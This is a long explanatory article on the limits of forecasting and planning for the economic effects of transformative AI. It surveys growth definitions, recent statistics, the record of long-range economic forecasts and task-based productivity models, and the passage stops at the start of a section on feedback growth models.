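# Can a Post-Singularity Economy Be Planned in Advance? The Limits of Forecasting the Economic Effects of Transformative AI

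## What is a post-singularity economy, and what would it mean to plan for one?

A post-singularity economy is a hypothetical economy in which artificial intelligence (AI) does most of the work, including research, and growth or institutions have broken with past patterns. Some economists and AI developers think the technology for it could arrive within a decade, while others expect little change from the last ten years. Governments make decisions about pensions, public debt, schools and wage taxes that last for decades, and in most of them they assume the economy of 2045 will be a richer version of today's. If that assumption may be wrong, can governments do anything useful about it now?

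### Two meanings of "singularity"

The word has an economic meaning and a looser, older one about prediction.

Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, uses the term "singularity" for the moment when progress in computing crosses some boundary and economic growth begins to accelerate sharply. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two versions. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit but stays finite on any given date. For example, it might be 3% in one decade, 10% a few decades later, and 50% after that. In a "Type II" explosion, output becomes infinite by a particular date. Suppose an economy takes ten years to double, then five, then two and a half, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then fit within twenty years. No real economy will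 produce infinite output, so a Type II result is best read as meaning that growth would speed up until it hit something the model leaves out, such as a physical limit or a task that machines cannot do.

The other meaning concerns what people can know. Nordhaus also mentions this meaning, comparing the singularity to the event horizon of a black hole, and traces the word to the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam. In 1958 Ulam recalled a conversation with John von Neumann about a point beyond which human affairs "as we know them, could not continue". The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge later made this the popular sense. His *Technological Singularity* (1993) describes a point where "our old models must be discarded".

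Either of these can happen without the other. Growth could explode along a path that an equation describes exactly, and a forecaster with that equation could predict it. Or output could grow at an unremarkable 3% while work, firms and politics changed so much that the old models of all three stopped working. The difference matters for planning because economists can at least look for signs of the growth version in data. Nordhaus did so for the United States and concluded in 2017 that the singularity was not near. It is much harder to say how to test for the other version.

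### What the growth rates mean

The size of a growth rate is easier to grasp as a doubling time. An economy that grows at a rate *g* each year doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + *g*) years.

| Annual growth | Years for output to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | 41 | 118 |
| 2.5% | 28 | 128 |
| 5% | 14 | 163 |
| 10% | 7.3 | 259 |
| 30% | 2.6 | 1,379 |

Economists usually use the term "explosive growth" to mean growth many times faster than in recent history, and often set the threshold at 30% a year. At 2.5% annual growth, an economy is about a tenth larger after a four-year parliamentary term. At 30%, it is nearly three times as large, and any budget, pension formula or tax threshold fixed in money terms at the start has lost most of its meaning. The one precedent for an acceleration on this scale is the Industrial Revolution, which took generations. Trammell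 and Korinek note in *Economic growth under transformative AI* that it raised world growth from near zero to a little over 2% a year.

### Transformative AI, timelines and take-off

Transformative AI is AI whose effect on the economy would be at least as large as that of the Industrial Revolution, a definition that goes back to Holden Karnofsky of the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal point out that this definition concerns outcomes, whereas the more familiar term artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, concerns the technology. An AGI that was never used outside the laboratory would therefore not count as transformative.

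A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability, and much of the confusion about timelines comes from leaving that level vague. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, distinguishes three dates: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it enters widely used products; and when productivity, jobs or security measurably change. The gaps between these dates can be long. Productivity gains across US manufacturing arrived two to four decades after factories adopted electricity. Software can spread faster because it is distributed over the internet, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right. Forecasts can differ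 widely even within one survey. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labor.

Take-off speed is how fast AI, or its effect on the economy, goes from roughly human level to far beyond it. Even if a finance ministry knew that human-level AI would arrive in 2035, it would not know whether it had eighteen months or thirty years to adjust after that.

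### What to watch in the statistics

Total factor productivity (TFP), the usual measure of technical progress, is output per unit of labor and capital combined. If a bakery doubles its ovens and bakers and bakes twice as much bread, its TFP stays the same, but if the same bakers bake more with the same ovens, its TFP rises. Labor productivity, which is output per hour of work, is easier to measure, but it can rise either because methods improve or because each worker gets more equipment.

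The labor share is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest, the capital share, goes to owners of capital. A tax system that relies on wages needs the labor share to stay high, but in some models of advanced AI that share falls toward zero.

Labor-force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It captures people the unemployment rate misses, because those who give up looking no longer count as unemployed. In November 2026, for example, US unemployment fell to 4.0%, but IBTimes UK's *US Payrolls Remain Virtually Flat in November as Unemployment Holds at 4%* reports that the labor force also shrank by 178,000 and participation slipped to 61.8%. Economists named retirement and tighter immigration as possible reasons.

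### AI and the economy in late 2026

AI's abilities are now considerable, but national economic figures show little effect from them. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (2026) gave language models the plans economists had filed for their experiments, and the models predicted 3,068 results substantially better than simple benchmarks. It also notes that AI already outperforms people at forecasting geopolitical events. In February, OpenAI described one of its coding models as instrumental in creating itself. Yet *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), finds that most US firms use AI lightly or not at all, that its effects on jobs look small and mixed, and that the recent pickup in productivity probably has older causes. That paper mostly reflects the position in June, but newer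 figures are consistent with it. Output per hour rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*. This is no faster than the 2.2% average since late 2019, three years before ChatGPT. Executives told Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, that companies have bought AI tools but most have not worked out what to do next.

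AI does show up in spending. The Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026) put US growth at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% the quarter before, with investment among the main causes. Building a data center adds to GDP whatever the center later produces, but only if the money stays in the country. Canada imports about three-quarters of its computer equipment, and Royal Bank of Canada economists cited in Global News' *AI is not adding to Canada's GDP* estimate that the net effect of such spending on growth there is roughly zero.

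The US labor share fell to 53.0% in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since records began in 1947, according to The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). Believers in transformative AI would expect such a fall, but the share had been declining since about 2000, so the latest figure is weak evidence of any recent cause.

### Forecasts, scenarios and deep uncertainty

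A point forecast gives one number. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026) surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public, and the median respondent in every group expected US growth of 2.5% a year. Official and private baselines were 2.0% for the medium run and 1.7% for the long run.

A conditional forecast is a prediction of what follows if some event happens. The same survey also asked people to forecast the economy assuming "rapid" progress, in which AI surpasses humans at many cognitive and physical tasks. Such forecasts are useful to a planner but hard to check, because nobody can score them unless the condition comes about. They are also conditional on AI progress rather than on policy. Sarma and colleagues complain that an official who is told an event has a 20% chance of happening learns little about whether a given decision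 would change the odds.

A scenario describes one possible future, with or without an estimate of its likelihood. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) sets out five scenarios for economic growth, including one in which humanity dies out. In another, which follows the AI writer Leopold Aschenbrenner, growth reaches 30% a year or more by the end of the decade. In a third, which follows Goldman Sachs, AI adds 7% to world output over ten years, or about 0.7% a year, which would barely change a treasury's forecasts.

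Governments planning for advanced AI seem to face deep uncertainty, in which people cannot agree on the right model or on the probabilities to put into it. A life insurer, by contrast, faces ordinary risk, because it does not know which customers will die this year but has good tables of how many will. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data still reach very different conclusions about advanced AI. Averaging their forecasts does not help much. If 2.5% growth has a 90% chance and 30% growth a 10% chance, the average is 5.25%, which matches neither future and would be a poor basis for a budget in either. The usual advice under deep uncertainty is to look for a robust policy, one that does acceptably well in many different futures even if it is best in none.

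### Three things people call planning

The word "planning" covers at least three activities, and they ask very different things of a forecaster.

Under a fixed program, the government decides in advance what it will do and when, such as opening a retraining scheme of a stated size in 2029 or introducing a new tax on capital in 2030. This requires a forecast that is roughly right about the date and size of the change.

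Legislators can write a rule that responds to events without knowing when those events will happen. The rule uses a trigger, a measurable condition written into law in advance. When the economy meets the condition, a policy starts or expands. Longer unemployment benefits could begin automatically if labor force participation fell by two percentage points in a year. Legislators need to choose the right statistic and be able to trust it, which is hard because early estimates can change substantially. Revisions cut the estimate of US job creation for September 2026 from 60,000 to 3,000 and raised the estimate of third-quarter growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Legislators also have to allow for lead time, the time from deciding on a policy to its having an effect.

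A government can build the capacity to respond without committing to a particular policy. This requires statisticians who can measure what AI is doing, officials who understand it, and agencies with the staff and legal powers to act quickly. Sarma and colleagues want monitoring that works more like quantitative finance than like an annual review. Building this capacity requires the least forecasting, but on its own it does nothing to prevent lock-in, where an early outcome, such as who owns the capital, becomes very hard to change later.

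Much of the dispute over planning depends on which of these meanings people have in mind. Economists such as Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek argue for acting now. In *Introduction for "The Economics of Transformative AI"*, they hold that even an uncertain prospect of transformative AI demands serious preparation, and their research agenda warns that it could be too late once the technology is here. Sarma and colleagues favor flexible institutions. They argue that fixed investments will not be enough if AI moves faster than expected, so governments should prepare for a range of futures and set clear points at which to reconsider their plans. *Kurzweilomics Revisited* (2026), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, makes the case for waiting, arguing that it is premature to stake public finances on AGI while growth shows no clear break from its trend.

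The first and last of these disagree less than they seem to. Agrawal and colleagues are introducing a book of economic analysis that makes no policy recommendations, under its publisher's rules, so they mostly ask for research capacity. FAI argues against leaving a government's debts and its health and pension promises alone on the bet that AI will pay for them. A finance minister could fund the research without making that bet. The harder disagreement is over measures that cost real money, or take something away from somebody, before the evidence is available.

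## How accurate have long-range economic forecasts been?

Governments already depend on forecasts that run for decades. The US Social Security Administration projects growth, inflation and interest rates up to 75 years ahead, and economists who estimate the cost of climate change need figures for world income in 2100 and beyond. There is little evidence of how accurate such long-range forecasts have been, because few forecasters stated their predictions in a form that anyone could later check.

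### Why old forecasts are hard to score

In 2019, Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy investigated the accuracy of forecasts made ten or more years ahead, because the foundation makes such forecasts when it decides on grants. His report, *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, mostly explains why he learned so little.

Many old forecasts are too vague to check. One from 1964 predicted that automation would advance to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000, but it is unclear whether a chess computer would count, or a program that did well only on IQ tests. Another from the same year predicted "reliable" weather forecasts between 1972 and 1988, with no indication of how often a reliable forecast could be wrong. By contrast, the 1980 forecast that world population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000 is easy to check (it reached a little over 6.1 billion). Even a precisely worded forecast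 can be hard to check. A 1967 forecast gave the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but one of the two sources that could settle it counted from age 15, and the two disagreed substantially.

Most old forecasts also lack probabilities, and tend to use words like "possibly" or "likely" or give no indication of confidence at all. This makes their accuracy harder to judge, because a forecaster who is right half the time did well if she gave each prediction a 50% chance and badly if she gave each 90%.

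Another problem is that a forecast can be right without showing skill. Anyone could correctly predict that world population will exceed five billion in ten years. To measure skill, a researcher has to compare the forecast with a naive method, such as extending the existing trend, and for most old forecasts that comparison isn't available. Muehlhauser adds that forecasters had little incentive to try hard. As far as he could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies ever went back to check them. Few studies were designed to show which methods made a forecast accurate, and it is unclear how far lessons from one kind of forecasting apply to another. He commissioned a follow-up study of several hundred old forecasts and found that hard to learn from too.

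People who disagree about whether long-range forecasting works tend to cite a few famous successes or failures, which do little to settle the question.

### A test that took 25 years

The closest thing to a proper test of long-range forecasts is a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. In 1988 and 1997, he asked people to estimate the probabilities of events up to 25 years away. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2024), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, scored these forecasts after the last outcomes became known in 2022.

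In each year forecasters judged how likely each of 21 countries or groups was to declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible secessions and border changes. Tetlock chose these subjects because they change slowly enough to give forecasters some chance. He wanted questions that were easier than who will be US president in 25 years, but harder than whether Iceland will build a bomb. Three countries on the nuclear list declared themselves nuclear powers, India and Pakistan in 1998 and North Korea in 2006. Nine of the 40 secessions and border changes happened.

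He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which squares the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 and a non-event as 0. A 90% forecast scores (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything gets 0.25. The base-rate columns below show the score for giving every case the true average frequency of change, which nobody could have known in advance.

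| Years ahead | Nuclear: specialists | Nuclear: others | Nuclear: base rate | Borders: specialists | Borders: others | Borders: base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

Specialists in nuclear proliferation were more accurate on that subject than other forecasters. They gave countries that acquired nuclear weapons within 25 years an average probability of 72%, compared with 52% from the others, and they raised fewer false alarms. One specialist wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was 5 to 10 years away. Specialists in borders were no more accurate on their subject than the others, although both groups beat the base rate. Accuracy fell on both subjects as forecasts extended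 further into the future, and error grew about two and a half times as fast for borders as for proliferation.

In the study, people who gave an event a 10% chance or more over five years mostly did not raise their estimates enough for 10 and 25 years. If the chance of an event is *f* in each period and the periods are independent, the chance that it happens at least once in *T* periods is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*T*. An official who puts the chance of an economic break at 2% a year, and sees no reason for it to change, should put it at about 40% over 25 years.

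Only 13 people took part in this study in 1988, four of them specialists, and 34 in 1997. Participants spent about a minute on each country. Tetlock and colleagues admit that they chose questions that forecasters had a reasonable chance of getting right, and that the period was a calm one. The study didn't cover economics, so it would be a mistake to read it as a verdict on that field. Tetlock's earlier and much larger project included economic forecasts one to five years ahead, and experts had trouble beating simple base rates on macroeconomic indicators.

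### Income in 2100

The most careful long-range estimates of economic growth were made for climate policy. In *Uncertainty in Forecasts of Long-Run Economic Growth*, Christensen, Gillingham and Nordhaus (2018) put the median growth of world income per person from 2010 to 2100 at 2.1% a year, with a standard deviation of 1.1 percentage points. They compared a survey of experts with a statistical analysis of past trends, and both gave more uncertainty than studies of climate damage usually assume.

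A percentage point sounds small until it compounds. Income that grows at a rate *g* for 90 years multiplies by (1 + *g*)^90.

| Growth per year | Where it lies in the forecast | Income in 2100, as a multiple of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0% | one standard deviation below the median | 2.4 |
| 2.1% | median | 6.5 |
| 3.2% | one standard deviation above the median | 17 |

If the distribution is roughly normal, there is about a two-in-three chance that the actual figure will fall between the top and bottom rows, and the top row is seven times the bottom one. A pension system or public debt that looks manageable in the richer economy could be unaffordable in the poorer one.

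The individual experts disagreed more than the pooled figure suggests. The Modeling Uncertainty Project's *Expert Survey on Long-Run Economic Growth* (2015), a set of slides from an early stage of the survey, shows the first 11 experts' answers. Their central estimates ranged from 0.6% to 4.3% growth a year, which over 90 years would multiply incomes by 1.7 and 44 respectively. The experts also differed in how uncertain they were. One expert's answers imply a two-in-three chance that growth over the whole period would average between about 2.2% and 2.5%. Another expert's range was more than twelve times as wide.

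The experts' median forecast of 2.1% a year is close to the recent growth rate. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* reports that world income per person grew 2.07% a year between 1950 and 2024. The survey's organizers had also given the experts a chart of growth from 1900 to 2000. This doesn't make 2.1% a bad guess, but the experts were mostly predicting that the future would resemble the century on the chart.

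Suppose explosive growth raises income by 30% a year for one decade, and income grows by 2.1% a year for the other 80 years. Income then multiplies by about 73, an average of 4.9% a year over the whole period. That average is two and a half standard deviations above the forecast's median, and under a normal distribution the probability of growth that high is well under 1%. A planner who uses this forecast is therefore assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that transformative AI is very unlikely to cause growth this fast.

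### What statistics alone can do

Long-run growth can also be forecast without relying on experts. In *An Econometric Model of International Long-run Growth Dynamics*, Müller, Stock and Watson (2019) used data on income per person in 113 countries, home to 97% of the world's people, for as much of the period from 1900 to 2017 as records allow. They filtered out booms and recessions by keeping only movements that last longer than about 15 years. They then split each country's path into a global trend and the country's position above or below it, and projected both forward a century.

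The result is close to the experts' forecast. It puts world growth at 2.0% a year over 100 years, with a two-in-three chance that it falls between 1.1% and 3.0%. For the United States over the next 50 years, the range is 0.6% to 2.7%. Americans would be about a third richer after 50 years at the low end, and nearly four times as rich at the high end.

This model, unlike the survey, allows a kind of test. Müller and colleagues re-estimated it using only data up to 1977, 1987 or 1997 and compared its predictions with what happened next. If the predicted ranges were right, a quarter of countries should have landed in the lowest quarter of their range. From the 1977 starting point, 57% did after 20 years and 46% after 40, so the predictions would have been much too high. The later starting points gave better results. These figures measure how countries did relative to the global trend. For the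 trend itself, there are only six overlapping results, and all six fell below the model's median, though not by enough to reject the model.

The width of the forecast depends heavily on how far the world's underlying growth rate can drift over the decades, which is also the part of the model that matters most to anyone worried about a break in growth. Müller and colleagues found that 118 years of data contain almost no information about this drift. They had to start from an assumption, and the estimation barely changed it. Halving the assumed drift narrows the two-in-three range for world growth to between 1.5% and 2.9%, while increasing it by half widens the range to between 0.7% and 3.1%.

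Other choices also affect how wide a forecast's range is. *Long-term prediction intervals of economic time series* (2020) applied different methods to US figures and got wider ranges for GDP than an earlier paper by Müller and Watson. *The Social Cost of Carbon* used the century-long forecast to estimate the damage from carbon emissions, and cut off roughly the top and bottom 1% because the incomes there seemed implausibly large or small. That is sensible for estimating the cost of carbon, but it also removes the futures in which AI matters most.

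In *An Empirical Evaluation of Some Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Lunsford and West (2024) tested how far ahead economic forecasting models stay reliable, using data from 23 mostly rich countries. They built ranges that should have contained the true average 68% of the time and counted how often they did. Some simple models passed this test at 10 and 25 years, but none passed at 50.

### The record of official forecasters

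The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which prepares budget projections for the US Congress, is one of the few forecasters that publish their own errors. Its economic forecasts available for comparison date back to 1976, but CBO (2025) measures their accuracy over only two and five years.

CBO (2026) reports that its projections for the coming budget year miss by an average of 6% on revenue and 3% on spending. Some of that error has little to do with economics. Its January 2025 projection was $203 billion below actual revenue, and customs duties made up $114 billion of the gap because the new administration raised tariffs after the projection came out. Edward Lazear, a former White House economist quoted by the Cato Institute, calculated that CBO's growth forecasts for the following year missed by an average of 1.7 percentage points between 1999 and 2013. Growth averaged only about 2% in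 those years, though they included the worst recession since the 1930s.

Economists forecast poorly a year ahead, yet they offer figures for 2100. Average growth over decades is easier to forecast than growth in a single year because recessions and recoveries partly cancel out. In Müller and colleagues' results, the range for average growth is narrower over 100 years than over 50. But planners need to forecast levels, such as the size of the tax base or the cost of pensions, and errors in levels accumulate over time.

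In January 2001 the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) projected federal surpluses totaling $5.6 trillion for 2002 to 2011. The government instead ran deficits of about $6 trillion. By CBO's own later accounting, most of the difference came from new laws, including tax cuts and war spending, and the rest came from the economy and technical errors. CBO has to assume that current law will continue, so its projection was conditional, and the law changed almost at once. A later miss had more to do with the economy itself. By 2014 CBO had cut its 2007 estimate of what the US economy could sustainably produce in 2017 by 7.3%, and it attributed only part of the revision to the recession.

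Money and Banking's *Forecasting Trend Growth*, an essay on an economics blog, concludes from past projections of this kind that economists are not very good at forecasting trend growth. It is less clear why the projections swing so much, which Equitable Growth's *Long-Run Real GDP Forecasts* calls perhaps the most important question in macroeconomics. Forecasters may be struggling to tell lasting changes from temporary ones, or short shocks may actually affect growth for decades.

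Nobody has yet checked a 75-year Social Security projection against the full period it covers, because none of those periods has ended. NBER's *Evaluating Long-Horizon Macroeconomic Forecasts* (2022) compares the agency's projections for 2021 to 2045 with those from an earlier version of Lunsford and West's models. The growth projections are similar, at 1.6% a year from Social Security and 1.5% from the models. For long-term interest rates, Social Security projected 4.1%, while the models projected 1.0%, with a range that reached only 3.7%. Ten-year US Treasury yields then rose to around 4% from 2023, so the officials' judgment has so far been more accurate than the statistical models, though most of the period is still to come.

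### Forecasts about machines and work

Economists have argued for two centuries about what machines will do to workers, and almost none of it would pass Muehlhauser's tests.

David Ricardo had thought machines benefited every class, but he changed his mind in 1821, when he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of *On the Principles of Political Economy and Taxation*. In his example, a capitalist has £20,000, of which £7,000 is in buildings and tools and £13,000 pays for labor, and he earns £2,000 a year. For one year he sets half his workers to building a machine worth £7,500. At the end he is as rich as before, but after taking his usual profit he has only £5,500 left to spend on labor, so more than half of his workers lose their jobs.

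Ricardo's forecast about wages fits Allen's estimates for Britain better before 1840 than after. The economic historian Robert Allen, in *Engels' Pause* (2009), estimates that output per worker rose 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose 90% and real wages rose 123%. Other historians' figures show somewhat higher wage growth in the early period. Ricardo gave no dates, so people could cite the first period as evidence for his forecast and the second as evidence against it.

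In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the advanced countries would be four to eight times as high within a hundred years, provided there were no important wars and no great rise in population. Neither condition held. Even so, income per person has since risen roughly fivefold in Britain and seven- or eightfold in the United States. Both figures fall within his range, even though he made the forecast in the first year of the Great Depression. He based it on compound growth, noting that capital growing at 2% a year would multiply about seven and a half times in a century.

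Keynes also thought that people this rich would work about 15 hours a week. With four years to go, the full-time week in both countries is still about 40 hours, and far more women do paid work than in 1930. He expected most people to reach a point where they had enough, but they took much of their gains as goods and services, including ones that nobody could buy in 1930. His income forecast extended a trend, while his forecast of working hours required him to guess how people would respond to being richer. That should worry anyone who hopes to plan for a much richer economy, since a finance ministry that knew the correct growth rate for the next 50 years could still misjudge how many people would want to work.

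In the early 1960s, many Americans feared that computers and automatic machinery would soon cause mass unemployment. Congress created a National Commission on Technology, Automation, and Economic Progress in 1964, and its report, *Technology and the American Economy* (1966), concluded that "technology eliminates jobs, not work". The commission looked for a break in the productivity statistics, but found only that growth in output per hour had risen from about 2% a year before the Second World War to a little over 3% after it. It attributed the high unemployment of the previous years to weak demand, but still recommended a minimum income and a program of public jobs for people who lost out.

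The commission was right on the main question. By 1976 about 16 million more Americans had jobs than in 1966. Unemployment was higher by then, but an oil shock and a deep recession contributed more to the increase than machines did. The main surprise of the 1970s was that productivity growth slowed, the opposite of what had alarmed Congress.

*The Future of Employment* (2013), by Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, is the best-known modern forecast. It put 47% of US jobs at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had machine-learning researchers label 70 occupations as automatable or not. They then trained an algorithm to predict those labels from traits such as how much originality, persuasion or manual dexterity a job needs, and used it to estimate the probability of automation for 702 occupations. The estimate was 94% for accountants and under 1% for recreational therapists.

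"The Future of Employment" (Frey and Osborne, 2013) estimated which US jobs machines could technically do, "perhaps" within a decade or two. Ten years later, US employers had about 20 million more people on their payrolls, including more accountants, whose work the paper had rated highly automatable. Many commentators call the forecast a failure, which is only partly fair. Frey and Osborne said explicitly that they were not predicting how many jobs would be lost, and the second decade runs until 2033. But a forecast with no firm deadline and no stated effect on employment is very hard to prove wrong, and newspapers reported it as though it were a count of lost jobs.

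The number also depended on the method. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in a paper for the OECD, looked at the tasks that individual workers reported doing instead of treating everyone in an occupation alike, and got 9%. A later OECD study, Georgieff and Milanez's *What happened to jobs at high risk of automation?* (2021), checked a related set of risk scores against actual employment. Between 2012 and 2019, employment across 21 countries grew 18% in the low-risk occupations and 6% in the high-risk ones. Scores of this kind therefore had some value for ranking occupations, but the headline figure was useless for predicting how many people would have work.

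### The telephone operators

Forecasts like these compare the world before and after a machine is adopted, and tend to leave out the transition. That transition can take a long time, as it did for telephone operators.

Almon Strowger patented an automatic telephone exchange in 1891. AT&T, which ran most of the American network, began replacing its operators on a large scale only at the end of the 1910s, and the last manual exchange in its system closed in 1978. *Organizational Frictions and Increasing Returns to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) attributes the delay to AT&T's dependence on operators, who did more than connect calls. The company had built its billing, equipment and much of its organization around them, and had to change all of that too. Automation paid off first in big cities, where the number of possible connections had made manual switching unwieldy. A forecaster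 who knew in 1892 that the technology worked and would eventually replace nearly every operator could still have been wrong about the date by several decades.

The same two economists then studied what happened to the workers. Telephone operation was one of the most common jobs for young American women in the early twentieth century, and between 1920 and 1940 AT&T mechanized more than half of its network, city by city. *Answering the Call of Automation* (2024) compares cities that switched at different times. Most of the operators' jobs in a city disappeared soon after the switch. Young women who came of age afterwards were as likely to have jobs as before, because secretarial and restaurant work grew to fill the gap, even during the Depression. But women who were operators at the time of the switch were more likely, ten years later, to be in lower-paid work or to have stopped working than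 similar women elsewhere.

A forecast of total employment would not have shown them, since the total hardly changed. A government that wanted to help would have needed to know which cities were next, and AT&T knew that well in advance.

### A record from one era

Nearly all of this evidence comes from a period of steady growth. In Müller and colleagues' data, US income per person grew 1.4% a year from 1901 to 1930, 2.2% over the next thirty years, 2.5% over the thirty after that, and 1.5% from 1991 to 2017. These averages stayed within about one percentage point of each other through two world wars, the Depression, and the spread of electricity, antibiotics and the computer. When growth is this steady, forecasts that the future will look like the past are usually more accurate than forecasts of upheaval. That is a good reason to start from a base rate of about 2% and to ask for strong evidence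 before moving away from it.

The record of forecasts made within one economic period tells us much less about whether that period will end than about growth within it. An economist in 1750 who had scored five centuries of growth forecasts would have found that "almost no growth" was the most accurate every time. Thomas Malthus gave a fair account of how population had held down living standards through most of history, but he published it in 1798, just as it was ceasing to be true of Britain.

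Tetlock and colleagues tested how much their forecasters' scores depended on whether a disaster had occurred. In 1997, the proliferation specialists thought nuclear war less likely than the other forecasters did, and they scored better because no war occurred. When the researchers recalculated the scores as if a war had broken out within ten years, the specialists did worse than everyone else (0.85 against 0.73, where lower is better). In a calm period, the forecasters who think disaster least likely score best, whether or not their reasoning is sound. Economists who expect about 2% growth have also built their good record in a calm period.

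Decades without a break in growth are weak evidence against a small yearly risk of one. If the risk had been 1% every year since 1950, the chance of getting through 75 years without a break would be 47%, so the record doesn't rule out a risk of that size. If the risk had been 4% a year, the chance would be under 5%, so the record is evidence against a risk that high. Both calculations assume that the risk stayed constant, but people who expect transformative AI reject that assumption. They think the risk was close to zero before the technology existed and is rising now.

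Forecasters also lack a usable base rate for major breaks in economic growth. Historians usually count two, the coming of agriculture and the Industrial Revolution. Two in about 12,000 years suggests a chance of less than 1% in the next 50. But forecasters could measure the interval between breaks in economic output instead of years, on the view that a larger economy tries out more ideas. Much of all economic output in history dates from the last few decades, so another break looks much closer on that measure. Forecasters can't tell from the historical record which measure is right. They need a theory of what makes growth speed up and whether AI would do it.

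## Why do economic models of transformative AI give such different answers?

Economists have several theories of what makes growth speed up, and they disagree widely when they apply them to AI. One well-known calculation estimates that AI will add 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. Another model, under its default settings, projected that the world economy would grow 23% in 2027. Both use fairly standard economics. Most of the gap comes from what each model leaves out, and from a few numbers that nobody has measured.

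### Adding up the savings

The simplest models rest on a 1978 theorem by the economist Charles Hulten. If a task makes up 5% of the economy and a new tool cuts its cost by 20%, productivity across the whole economy rises by about 5% × 20%, or 1%. An economist can then estimate the effect of AI from only the share of the economy it affects and the average cost saving.

In *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, Acemoglu (2025) applied this formula to the evidence available in 2024. He started from estimates that AI could do or help with about 20% of the work in the US economy, and that businesses would find it profitable for only 23% of that work within ten years. So AI would affect 0.20 × 0.23 = 4.6% of the economy. Early experiments suggested that AI saved about 27% of labor costs on the tasks where it was used, or roughly 15% of total costs, since most tasks also use equipment. The gain in total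 factor productivity (TFP) is then 0.046 × 0.15, or about 0.7% over ten years, which is 0.07 percentage points a year.

Those inputs describe the chatbots of 2023. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) use the same formula with newer inputs in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from an institute that belongs to the AI company Anthropic. They estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of US work but that people used it for only about a tenth of that work, saving between a quarter and a third of the cost each time. Multiplying those figures together, and then by labor's 60% share of income, gives a US productivity gain from AI of about 0.3% so far. That is consistent with how little of AI's effect shows in the national statistics.

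They set out three scenarios for 2030 but don't say how likely each one is. The table shows the inputs for each scenario and the results the formula gives.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of work AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work actually done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Gain each time (in logarithms) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| TFP gain, from the formula | 0.7% | 3.2% | 14.4% |
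| GDP growth in 2030, from the full model | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

A gain of 0.30 means the cost falls by about a quarter, and a gain of 0.80 means it falls by more than half. Each of the first three rows rises by a factor of 2.5 to 3 from left to right, which is a fairly ordinary disagreement, but the three increases multiply to a twentyfold difference in productivity. GDP rises by more than TFP because businesses also build more capital to take over the work. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI.

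The obvious objection to this method is that it treats AI as a cheaper way to do today's work and ignores what AI might discover. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu dismissed AI's effect on research in a single sentence. It argues that even a mild change in research, such as more fields using heavy computing to make advances, could double productivity growth.

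Korinek and colleagues include research in their model, but it adds well under 1% to labor productivity by 2030 even in the extreme scenario, because the research budget rises in line with GDP. An economy that is 5% larger spends 5% more on research, which raises annual TFP growth from 1.00% to at most 1.05%. Research in this model never improves AI itself, since the economists set AI's progress by assumption. They say their estimate of the research effect is probably too low.

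Counting tasks one by one can also mislead. Philip Trammell, an economist who studies AI and growth, gave an example in an interview with Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Pamela Mishkin of OpenAI had to explain a point to him in an email and then discuss it with him on a video call. A language model could have written the email faster, but she would have had to learn the model's wording before the call, so it was quicker to write the email herself. A task count would predict that automating the email halves her work, but it saves her no time until AI can handle the call too. If much of office work is like this, the gains from AI will arrive later and more suddenly than task models predict. They could also be larger, because one AI system could hold far more related work in memory than a person can.

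### When AI makes more AI

A second group of models lets output feed back into growth. The simplest version is one equation, where *Y* is output and *a* and *b* are constants:

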